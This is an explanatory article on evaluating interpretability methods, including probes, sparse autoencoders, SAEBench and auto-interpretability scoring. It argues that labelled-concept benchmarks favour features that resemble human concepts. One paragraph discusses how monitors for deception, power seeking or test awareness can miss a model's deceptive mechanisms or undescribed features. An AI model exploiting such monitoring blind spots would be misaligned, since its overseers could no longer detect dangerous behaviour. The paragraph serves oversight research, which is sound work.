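# Evaluating interpretability without assuming that models share human concepts

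## What interpretability methods look for and how they are scored

Interpretability is the study of what information a neural network holds at each stage of its computation and how that information affects the output. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and training leaves them with a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have developed many methods for turning those numbers into something a person can inspect. These methods often produce different results for the same network, so researchers also need ways to score them.

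Suppose that a researcher runs two interpretability methods on the same language model. Method A returns a hundred components with clear names, such as text in French, dates, names of cities, and angry customer reviews. Method B returns eighty components of that kind and twenty that nobody can name. Each of the twenty responds strongly to some passages, but nobody can see what those passages have in common. If the researcher ranks the methods with a benchmark made of concepts that people chose beforehand, with labelled examples of each, the twenty components can't add to B's score, and A will probably win. That is the right result if the twenty are noise. But if the model really does draw twenty distinctions that people have no words for, B has described the model more fully and is ranked lower for doing so.

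### Activations, features and probes

For each input, a network computes a list of numbers at every layer, called the *activation*. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Some entries, or neurons, respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several things with no apparent connection. So researchers have largely moved from studying single neurons to studying directions in the space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. For example, a model's activation might shift along one particular direction whenever the text is in French.

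The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the word sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. For the ranking of A and B, a *concept* is a distinction between cases that a person or a model makes and uses, and a *feature* is a distinction that a model represents in its activations, whether or not people have a name for it.

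That last clause matters. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties of the input that people can understand. That definition would rule out B's twenty components before any test began. They preferred to leave room for features that people might not understand, and gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold and could find an important chemical structure that makes no sense to anyone at first. However, the condition is hard to keep out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept so that it need not have any natural human description, but then introduce features as representations that correspond to human-interpretable concepts. They also observe that most research focuses on concepts people readily understand and that other concepts are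 underexplored.

The simplest tool for finding a feature is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations. To look for sentiment, a researcher collects the model's activations on thousands of reviews, labels each review positive or negative, and fits a classifier, usually a linear one that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. If the classifier does well on new reviews, the activations contain information about sentiment, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to make an *intervention*, which means changing the activation on purpose and measuring what happens downstream. Training a probe also requires labels, so this method can only find properties that somebody thought to label.

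### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Methods that work without labels face the problem of *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The following example is adapted from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model has a single number $h$ to record both whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog. Starting from 0, the model adds 1 to $h$ if the text is in French and subtracts 1 if it mentions a dog. An $h$ of +1 then means that the text is in French and doesn't mention a dog, and −1 means the reverse. The scheme fails only for French texts that mention a dog, where $h$ is 0, the same as for texts with neither property. If each property occurs independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, so when each appears in one text in a hundred, the failure affects one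 text in ten thousand.

How accurately the features can be recovered depends on the decoder. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% in this example. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. As Shi and colleagues note, a low score for a linear probe therefore does not show that the feature is absent.

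Elhage and colleagues observed networks learning such arrangements during training. They had a small network represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is less certain that large language models use superposition. Barez and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis for those models, because neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

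If the hypothesis is right, a method has to recover a long list of features from a short list of numbers. The most common tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give in *SAEBench*, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer list $z$, with one entry for each unit, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

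$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one SAE unit, so the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up directions in the amounts that $z$ specifies. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$ and pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few units are active on any one input. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Researchers usually also fix the length of each direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every entry of $z$ and stretching the directions to compensate.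 Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) used this approach to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

The objective contains no words or labels. It assumes that features are directions and that few of them are present at once, but neither assumption mentions people. The loss alone still can't rank A and B, because a useless result can have a low loss. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited units, only one of them active at a time, which could rebuild every activation perfectly and explain nothing. Shi and colleagues review a less extreme case, an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two clusters of points in a 100-dimensional space. There were two features to find, but a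 randomly constructed set of 1,000 units reached a lower loss than the best set of two.

The same experimenters studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, represents a two-way distinction about the position of a name in a sentence. At least ten SAE units jointly represented it, and each fired on a small set of prompts with no visible theme. These units are real examples of B's nameless components, and they were pieces of an ordinary distinction. Nobody has established whether the pieces have separate roles in the model. A benchmark therefore cannot give credit merely for being unintelligible, because a method that produced fragments or noise would score very well.

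So researchers look for outside evidence about the units. Karvonen and colleagues note that nobody has ground-truth labels for the internal features of a language model, and their benchmark, SAEBench, includes a test of how well single units match concepts specified in advance. For another common score, a language model describes a unit in words, and researchers measure how well the description predicts when the unit is active. Both scores reward units that fit an existing vocabulary. A good name is also not strong evidence that a unit is real, because people shown the inputs that score highest along a random direction find patterns in them about as often as they do for the model's own neurons.

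### What people distinguish and what a model distinguishes

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew the underlying problem as two overlapping regions, where H is the set of concepts humans have and M is the set the machine has. H−M contains the concepts only humans have, and M−H those only the machine has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reproduce the diagram in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Their example for M−H is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern in the position that people have not yet identified.

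A labelled-concept test uses only concepts from H. It can reward a method for finding concepts in the overlap, but it can't measure whether the method finds those in M−H. It can also go wrong when it includes a concept from H−M, because the model has no such concept and a method that reports one is mistaken. Even within the overlap, Hewitt and colleagues expect most apparent matches to turn out to be near misses on inspection. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, which correlated reasonably well with human judgements of sentiment but very likely differs from them systematically. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, some of method A's names are also approximations, and the benchmark gives A full marks for them.

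*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, uses the same letters differently. M is all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The rest of M, $X = M \setminus H$, contains what the paper calls xeno-representations. This scheme leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. Its H also depends on the model, unlike Kim's H, which describes people and stays the same across models. Kim's version is more useful for thinking about benchmarks, because it allows for the case where a benchmark tests for a human concept that the model lacks.

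### How unfamiliar a feature can be

Neither diagram shows what it takes for a concept to count as one that people have. Having a word for a concept is a much stricter condition than being able to explain it in a paragraph. One of the hypothetical xeno-representations in Pierucci and colleagues' paper, the "Echoid", illustrates this uncertainty. It makes widely separated words more likely to share a particular feature of spelling. They say that people could describe this regularity completely, so it ought to belong to H.

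Features can differ from familiar human concepts to three degrees. In the mildest case, a feature has no name but is easy to describe. There is no word for "the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter a", but anyone can understand the phrase and check it. A labelled-concept test misses such a feature only because nobody put it on the list, and anyone who notices it can add it.

People can learn other features with effort, and the best evidence for this comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and showed positions that exemplified them to four top grandmasters. All four became better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may hold knowledge that humans don't yet have but can grasp. However, as Hewitt and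 colleagues describe the study, it concentrated on concepts that were both new and teachable, so it had little chance of finding any that humans can't grasp. World-class players are also very different from the people who normally write descriptions for a benchmark.

The last grade, an *alien representation*, is a feature that people cannot adequately express even after studying it. Pierucci and colleagues are mainly concerned with this grade. They argue that far more distinctions are possible inside a model than finite descriptions can cover, but they treat whether trained models use any of the indescribable ones as an open empirical question, and their examples are hypothetical. Hewitt and colleagues are more moderate. They call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable", which puts those concepts in the middle grade, and they concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary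 language, though perhaps only in a long and cumbersome way. They argue for coining new words because doing so is convenient and precise, and that argument would hold even if people could express everything in a model.

In practice the grades are hard to tell apart, because features of every grade look the same to someone who has failed to name them. Move 37 might belong to any grade. A feature's grade also depends on who examines it and for how long. A patient annotator might describe twelve of method B's twenty components in an afternoon, and a specialist might learn three more over a month. The last five would be either alien or artefacts of the method, and further failures to describe them would not show which.

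### Form, sharing and intelligibility

Pierucci and colleagues also separate three questions that discussions of this subject often conflate. The first is what geometric form a representation takes: a single direction, a circle, or a pattern spread over many parts of the network. The second is whether independently trained models have the same representation. The third is whether people can understand what it represents.

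Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Some models represent the days of the week around a circle, a shape that suits an SAE poorly, and the SAE may cover it with many units that each respond to a small arc. Someone inspecting one of those units might find it baffling, even though the days of the week are a familiar concept. Conversely, a single straight direction, the easiest form to detect, could carry a distinction that nobody can put into words. Similarly, if B's twenty components turned up again in a second model trained from scratch, that would be a good reason to think they were not noise, but it would not show whether people could learn them, because two models might well converge on a feature that is alien to people.

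Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that humans can understand, but they worked with a different definition, in which a feature is a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They called this definition slightly circular. It doesn't require that people understand the feature, but it comes close to requiring that networks share it. A feature found in only one model would then hardly count, even if that model relied on it heavily.

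The ranking of A and B matters for AI safety, where developers want to use interpretability to monitor models for dangerous behaviour. Monitors search for categories that people thought to specify, such as deception, power seeking or awareness of being tested. Even a search for a known category can fail. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may contain a mechanism for deception even when researchers find none in a simplified copy of it, which is what an SAE in effect provides. Pierucci and colleagues add that a model may act on a distinction that nobody thought to specify. They offer no confirmed case of an alien representation that causes harm, but a monitor will also miss a feature that could be described in one sentence if nobody has yet described it. A benchmark that ranks A above B steers developers towards the methods least likely to reveal such a feature.

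## Tests built on concepts that people have labelled

Researchers ran labelled-concept tests on image networks years before anyone applied SAEs to language models. The early tests are simple enough to show what the score depends on.

### Network Dissection and concept activation vectors

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared how interpretable different image networks are. They defined interpretability as alignment with human concepts, so they needed a list of concepts and a large set of images in which people had marked where each one appears. Their dataset, Broden, covers nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and eleven colours. They merged the labels so that every concept corresponds to an English word.

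Each unit in these networks produces a map of how strongly it responds at each place in an image. Network Dissection keeps the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses across the dataset and turns them into a mask, $M_k(x)$, which marks where unit $k$ responds strongly in image $x$. It then compares this mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ that people drew for concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

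The numerator is the area that both masks cover, and the denominator is the area that at least one covers. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it counts only for the one with the highest ratio. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

The threshold for assigning a label is low, so a label may fit a unit only loosely. In one case the method labelled a unit "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". The number of concepts with a detector also depends on how a layer arranges its information across units. Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units and replaced each unit with a random mixture of all of them. The change lost no information, and the rest of the network could undo it, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They concluded that a network's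 interpretability is separate from its ability to tell images apart. It also follows that this number can't measure how much a layer represents, since both versions of the layer represent the same things.

The list of concepts also limits the test. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit that matches an understandable concept will score poorly if Broden lacks that concept. In the lowest layer of one network they tested, raters accepted 82% of the labels that people had written for the interpretable units, but only 37% of the labels from Network Dissection, because Broden had too few colours and textures to cover features that people could easily describe. In the highest layer, the figures were 91% and 71%.

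A *concept activation vector* applies the same approach to directions. To find one for "dog", a researcher trains a linear probe to tell images with dogs from images without them, and uses the direction that separates the two groups. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much both methods depend on the labelled images by keeping the network fixed and switching between two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 units they labelled with Network Dissection, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They also computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts in each dataset. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), although each recognised its concept well in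 its own dataset. So even when people agree on the list of concepts, their choice of examples can change the results.

### The eight tests in SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with 4,000 to 65,000 units, on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They scored the SAEs on eight tests, most of which need material that people have labelled or sorted.

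| Test | Material that people supply | Does it presuppose human concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product types, sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics | Yes |
| Feature absorption | The first letter of each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary | Yes |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities (country, continent, language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field, gender) | Yes |
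| Spurious correlation removal | Biographies labelled by profession and gender; product reviews labelled by category and sentiment | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Biographies labelled by profession; reviews labelled by product category | Yes |
| Unlearning | Texts and questions about dangerous biology; general texts and questions on unrelated subjects | Yes, in the form of a topic |
| Automated interpretability | Ordinary text | No list, but a unit needs a description in words |
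| Loss recovered | Ordinary text | No |

*Sparse probing* finds the $k$ SAE units whose average activation differs most between examples with and without a concept. It trains a classifier on those units alone and reports its accuracy on new examples. Karvonen and colleagues use one, two and five units but focus on the results for one. They consider one unit per concept ideal for human readers, but note evidence that models may spread a concept over several. A method that correctly recovered a concept as three cooperating units would therefore score lower on the one-unit test than a method that packed the concept into a single unit.

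*Feature absorption* is a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. All pigs are mammals, so an SAE with a unit for pigs and a unit for mammals has to activate both whenever a pig appears. It can save an activation by learning one unit for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. SAEBench looks for this in spelling. The researchers train a probe for each first letter, with direction $p$, and identify the main SAE units for that letter. Sometimes those units fail to account for the letter on a word that the probe classifies correctly. The test then measures how much of the signal comes from other units:

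$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The test counts a unit as correct if it covers all words starting with S and as defective if it has exceptions. This standard is reasonable for a reader, but it assumes that the model's own category has no exceptions.

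*RAVEL*, a test that Karvonen and colleagues adopted from earlier work, measures whether an intervention on SAE units can change one fact in the model's output without changing others. For example, an algorithm learns which units to copy from the model's activation for "Tokyo" into its activation for "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the intervention makes the intended change and how well it preserves the other facts. Units therefore score well only if they affect the model's output, but people still decide which facts should be separable.

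*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that the researchers have biased on purpose. They train it to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. They then set to zero the SAE units most closely associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

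The three quantities are the accuracy after the change, the accuracy before it, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 75%, 60% and 90%, the score is 0.5. *Targeted probe perturbation* extends the idea to several classes. The researchers train a classifier for each profession, then set to zero the units most relevant to one profession, such as dentists. They measure how much more accuracy that profession's classifier loses than the others lose on average.

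In the *unlearning* test, the researchers pick units that are active on texts about dangerous biology and rarely active on general text. They force these units to negative values whenever the units activate, and measure how far the model's accuracy on biology questions falls. They count only settings in which accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

*Automated interpretability* measures how well a written description of a unit predicts when it is active. *Loss recovered* replaces the model's activation with the SAE's approximation and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next piece of text. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero, and $H^*$ its loss with the SAE's version, the score is

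$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

If the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations ablated, and 2.4 with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, the loss recovered is 0.95. This is the only one of the eight tests on which an SAE can do well even if people can't name any of its units. But, as with reconstruction error, an SAE can do well on it without separating the model's features correctly.

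### Why Matryoshka SAEs score well

The clearest winner in SAEBench was a design called the Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) described it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. An ordinary SAE has to rebuild the activation using all its units together. A Matryoshka SAE also has to rebuild it using only the first 128 units, say, and again using the first 512 and the first 2,048. Apart from technical terms, the training loss is the sum over these nested sets:

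$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ units. The early units have to do a lot with little, so they tend to learn broad and common features and leave the details to later ones.

With 40 to 200 units active at once, the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. All five presuppose human concepts. On absorption and spurious correlation removal, Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30 to 40%. Most designs became worse at separating concepts as they grew larger, while the Matryoshka design generally improved. It was slightly worse than the leading alternatives at reconstruction, a test that does not presuppose human concepts.

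One explanation is that Matryoshka SAEs divide the activation more accurately. Ordinary SAEs split broad features into fragments, and the nested design prevents some of this splitting. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) supports this explanation with a test on artificial activations, generated from 16,384 known features that are random directions with no human meaning. Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features best, again with poor reconstruction, and a fit to human vocabulary can't explain this result because the features have no names. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They got the same result with a deeper hierarchy. The experiment therefore supports the Matryoshka design for models whose features form hierarchies, but it doesn't show how many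 of a language model's features do.

The other explanation is that the design fits human hierarchies. Professions, languages and product categories are broad, frequent distinctions, which is why datasets with those labels exist. An SAE that puts such distinctions into single units will do well on these labels, whether or not it describes the rest of the model better. Both could be true, since a model trained on human writing may well organise much of what it learns in human categories, but the five wins aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

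Two other results weaken the case for the Matryoshka design but don't settle it. Its advantage on spurious correlation removal disappeared in Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the small model represents concepts such as professions only weakly. If so, the score there reflected what the model had learned more than the quality of the SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested training does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs. If the design simply recovered the model's own divisions, the random starting point should matter less.

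Two of the five wins also came on tests that now look unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's tests, including a newer version of sparse probing. One check scored SAEs trained on the synthetic data and a perfect SAE built from the true features. On spurious correlation removal, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 units instead of 10, better SAEs tended to score lower. Scores on targeted probe perturbation had almost no relation to SAE quality at the test's standard setting, and at larger settings they fell as training went on. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, recommends against using either test.

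### When a ranking on labelled concepts is safe

Even a perfectly reliable labelled-concept test can rank two methods wrongly. Suppose that a model uses ten features and that people have labelled six of them. Method A finds only those six. Method B finds five of them and all four unlabelled features. A scores 6/6 on the test and B scores 5/6, so A ranks higher, even though B found 9/10 of the features the model uses and A found 6/10.

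To state this generally, let $w$ be the share of features that have labels, $l$ the share of labelled features that a method recovers, and $u$ the share of unlabelled features that it recovers. Its true recovery is

$$R = w\,l + (1-w)\,u$$

but the benchmark reports only $l$. If A leads on the labelled features, it is really the better method only when

$$u_B - u_A < \frac{w}{1-w}\,(l_A - l_B)$$

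In the example, A would be better overall only if it trailed by less than 0.25 on the unlabelled features, but it trails by 1. This margin shrinks quickly as labels become scarcer. If one feature in a hundred has a label, a lead of ten percentage points on the labelled features offsets a deficit of only a tenth of a point on the rest. For a large model, the ranking is therefore reliable only if methods that recover labelled features better also recover unlabelled ones better.

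An SAE's scores on labelled concepts probably often reflect how well it finds other features too. An SAE with too little training will be bad at finding features of every kind, and a labelled test will show it. Chanin's synthetic experiments offer some evidence that a sample of features can be informative about the rest. Each sparse-probing task was to detect whether a particular known feature was active. When Chanin drew these features from the 4,096 most common, scores from a single unit had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones overall.

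But Chanin drew those features at random, whereas people label what is common, broad and easy to name. The choice of features mattered even in the synthetic data. When Chanin used the rarer features, which the SAEs had too few units to cover, the correlation was close to zero. SAEs that all score highly can also differ a lot. With 16 units per task, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on the common features, while the overall match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

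The condition is least likely to hold when two methods differ in design. More training data probably helps with both named and unnamed features, but a design that favours broad features over fine ones may do better on named features and worse on unnamed ones. Comparisons between the Matryoshka design and its rivals are of this kind.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that their supervised tests cover "a small subset of the vast space of concepts" in language models and examine only a fraction of each SAE's units. They argue that researchers should evaluate SAEs on properties that practitioners care about, and that a range of tests is the best substitute for a single ideal one. They keep the eight scores separate because any weighting would be arbitrary.

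Using a range of tests protects against the quirks of any one of them, but less so against a bias that most of them share, and six of the eight depend on human categories. The argument from practitioners' needs is stronger. Someone who wants to remove gender bias from a classifier needs a method that finds gender, and for that person A is the better choice. But someone who already has labels usually has a better tool than an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, probes trained with labels detected individual features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97, against about 0.88 for the best SAEs. The main reason to train an SAE is to find things that nobody has labelled, and these tests don't measure whether it does.

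### Whose concepts the lists contain

Every list of human concepts comes from particular people, and concepts differ between languages. Broden's eleven colours are the common English colour names. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, so a unit that responds only to light blue partly matches the English label "blue" but could closely match a Russian one. Differences in grammar matter more for language models. Turkish speakers choose between past-tense endings partly by whether they witnessed an event or learned of it indirectly. A model that writes good Turkish has to keep track of this distinction. It can be explained to an English speaker in a sentence, but none of SAEBench's tests cover it.

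Some benchmark designers deliberately choose familiar concepts. To build *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) started with more than 117 million entries in Wikidata, a public database. They removed obscure, abstract and ambiguous entries, kept about 16,000 that would be familiar to an average English speaker, and sampled 1,000 subjects from those. A language model then wrote five pairs of contrasting stories for each subject. An SAE scores well if some unit responds very differently to the two stories in a pair and some unit responds unusually to the subject. The score also includes a penalty related to sparsity.

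To validate the score, Gulko and colleagues compared it with SAEBench's interpretability scores, which they treated as the ground truth, and chose the penalty size that gave the best agreement. The two benchmarks then ordered 77% of pairs of SAEs the same way. This agreement shows that the new test can replace the old one, but any preference for familiar concepts in the old test would also raise the agreement. The comparison of designs also left out Matryoshka SAEs, for which the choice of test matters most, because they had no SAEBench scores.

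The position paper *Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs* (2026) criticises the related practice of comparing a language model's concepts with data from psychological studies of people. It argues that the data come from narrow, typically Western populations, that culture shapes how people think as well as what they think about, and that a model trained on text from around the world shouldn't be expected to match one group. The paper is about evaluating models, but its argument also applies to evaluating interpretability methods. If a model divides some domain as Turkish or Yoruba speakers do, a method that reports this correctly can be marked down when it is tested against a list of English concepts.

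Researchers could test fairly easily whether this changes the ranking of methods. They could ask speakers of several languages to write separate lists of concepts and label separate examples, then check whether the same SAE designs rank highest. There is reason to expect some change, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that switching between two datasets, both labelled in English, changed the labels of about half the units.

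Millière (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describes the bias as judging language models by human standards without adequate justification. A labelled-concept test has such a justification when its purpose is to find out whether a particular group of people can use a method's output. Researchers need a further argument to use the same score as evidence of how completely the method describes the model.

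### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks have mostly made labelled-concept tests more reliable. The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. In the original version with one unit, two SAEs must differ in accuracy by about 0.035 for a single run of each to separate them, compared with 0.004 in the larger version. The smaller threshold is useful because Karvonen and colleagues had found that sparse-probing scores fall in a narrow range. Even the larger version separated variants of the same design poorly. Adding datasets also leaves the error from sampling only what people label, although it reduces the error from a small sample. A hundred datasets about topics, languages and sentiment therefore give a more precise estimate of $l$ but no estimate of $u$.

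*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, which make predictions from a set of named concepts. Researchers can vary which concepts have labels and how accurate the labels are, and then trace a failure to the model or to the data. They can therefore study the effect of an incomplete list of concepts directly, at least for models that use human concepts by design. Researchers also still test concept recovery, as in *MAxBench* (2026).

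A more substantial change is to drop the list and ask people about the features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object that Network Dissection is limited to Broden's vocabulary and equates matching a listed concept with being interpretable. They trained SAEs on six image networks and showed participants examples of what activated each unit. Some participants then clicked where they expected the unit to respond in a new image, and others described the unit in their own words. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

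On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, a network trained to sort images into labelled categories scored 86. Four general-purpose networks of similar size, trained without such categories, scored between 71 and 80. Across the six networks, scores correlated at 0.84 with how closely a network's broad pattern of similarities matched people's judgements. Six networks are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that people find features easiest to understand when a network groups things roughly as they do. Colin and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose networks may have developed features that work well for their task but that people can't easily understand.

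This method can give credit to a feature that no dataset contains, if participants can understand it from a few pictures. All the participants were native English speakers, and a model trained on images and captions judged whether their descriptions were plausible. The score fairly measures how well such people understand a network's features. It would still be biased towards features that resemble human categories if it were used to measure how many of the network's features an SAE has found.

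## Scores based on written explanations, and what random controls show

Asking hundreds of people about every unit is slow, and one SAE can have tens of thousands of units, so researchers usually have language models write and check the descriptions. The resulting *auto-interpretability score* doesn't depend on a list of concepts, because a description can be anything that fits in a sentence, so it seems less biased towards familiar concepts than the labelled tests are.

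### How a language model scores a unit

OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the neurons scored 0.8 or more out of 1, according to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of such methods. The version in SAEBench works like this:

1. The researchers run about two million tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary text through the model and the SAE. For each unit, they collect the passages where it is most active, and some where it is less active.
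2. They highlight the tokens on which the unit is active and ask a language model for a description, such as "units of measurement".
3. They assemble a test of 14 passages, of which four activate the unit and ten are random.
4. They give a judge, also a language model, the description and the shuffled passages without highlighting. The judge predicts which passages activate the unit, and its accuracy is the unit's score.

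The SAE's score is the average over 1,000 units. A judge that always answered "none of them" would usually get ten of the 14 passages right, or 71%, so a score of 0.75 is only slightly better than that.

This form of the test is called *detection*. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In *simulation*, OpenAI's original form, the judge estimates how active the unit is on every token, and the score is the correlation between those estimates and the true values.

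Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE units score well above individual neurons, so the score does measure something, though it has not reliably distinguished one SAE design from another. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a caption-based version of the score matched people's judgments of explanation quality, while other standard metrics agreed neither with those judgments nor with one another. This gives the score some support as a measure of whether people will find a description helpful.

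It is a poorer measure of whether a unit is real. To score well, a unit has to respond to some regularity, and the describing model has to notice the regularity and express it in a way that the judge can apply. Suppose that a description covers a share $c$ of the passages that activate a unit and wrongly covers a share $f$ of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of both, a judge that applies the description perfectly has an accuracy of

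$$\frac{c + (1 - f)}{2}$$

A unit might respond to forty equally common kinds of passage that have no shared feature anyone can describe briefly. A sentence that covers twelve of them has $c = 0.3$. If it also covers a tenth of the other passages, the score is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The unit would score close to pure noise even if it responded to the same forty kinds every time and had a large effect on the model's output. A page-long description might raise the score to 0.95, so the test penalises units that need long descriptions.

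The test can also give scores that are too high. If a unit responds only to warnings about mixing medicines and the description says "medicine", the judge will still get nearly everything right, because few random passages are about medicine. Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often write overly broad descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues expect near misses between human and machine concepts, and most of these would therefore pass the test.

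How a test is built can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 SAE units on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such units. The site's software crops passages around the unit's strongest response, which falls on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating passages. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. When the marks on the inactive passages were placed at random, the rule's score fell to 0.880.

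The judges do not seem to have used this pattern, since they rarely followed it on the few items where it gave the wrong answer. SAEBench's passages have no marks, so this rule can't work there. Chen also found that the descriptions carry information. On ordinary text cut at random places, one judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right description, and 0.013 when it had a shuffled one. Still, a score of 0.84 means little without knowing what a rule that never reads the description would score.

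### Scoring without a description

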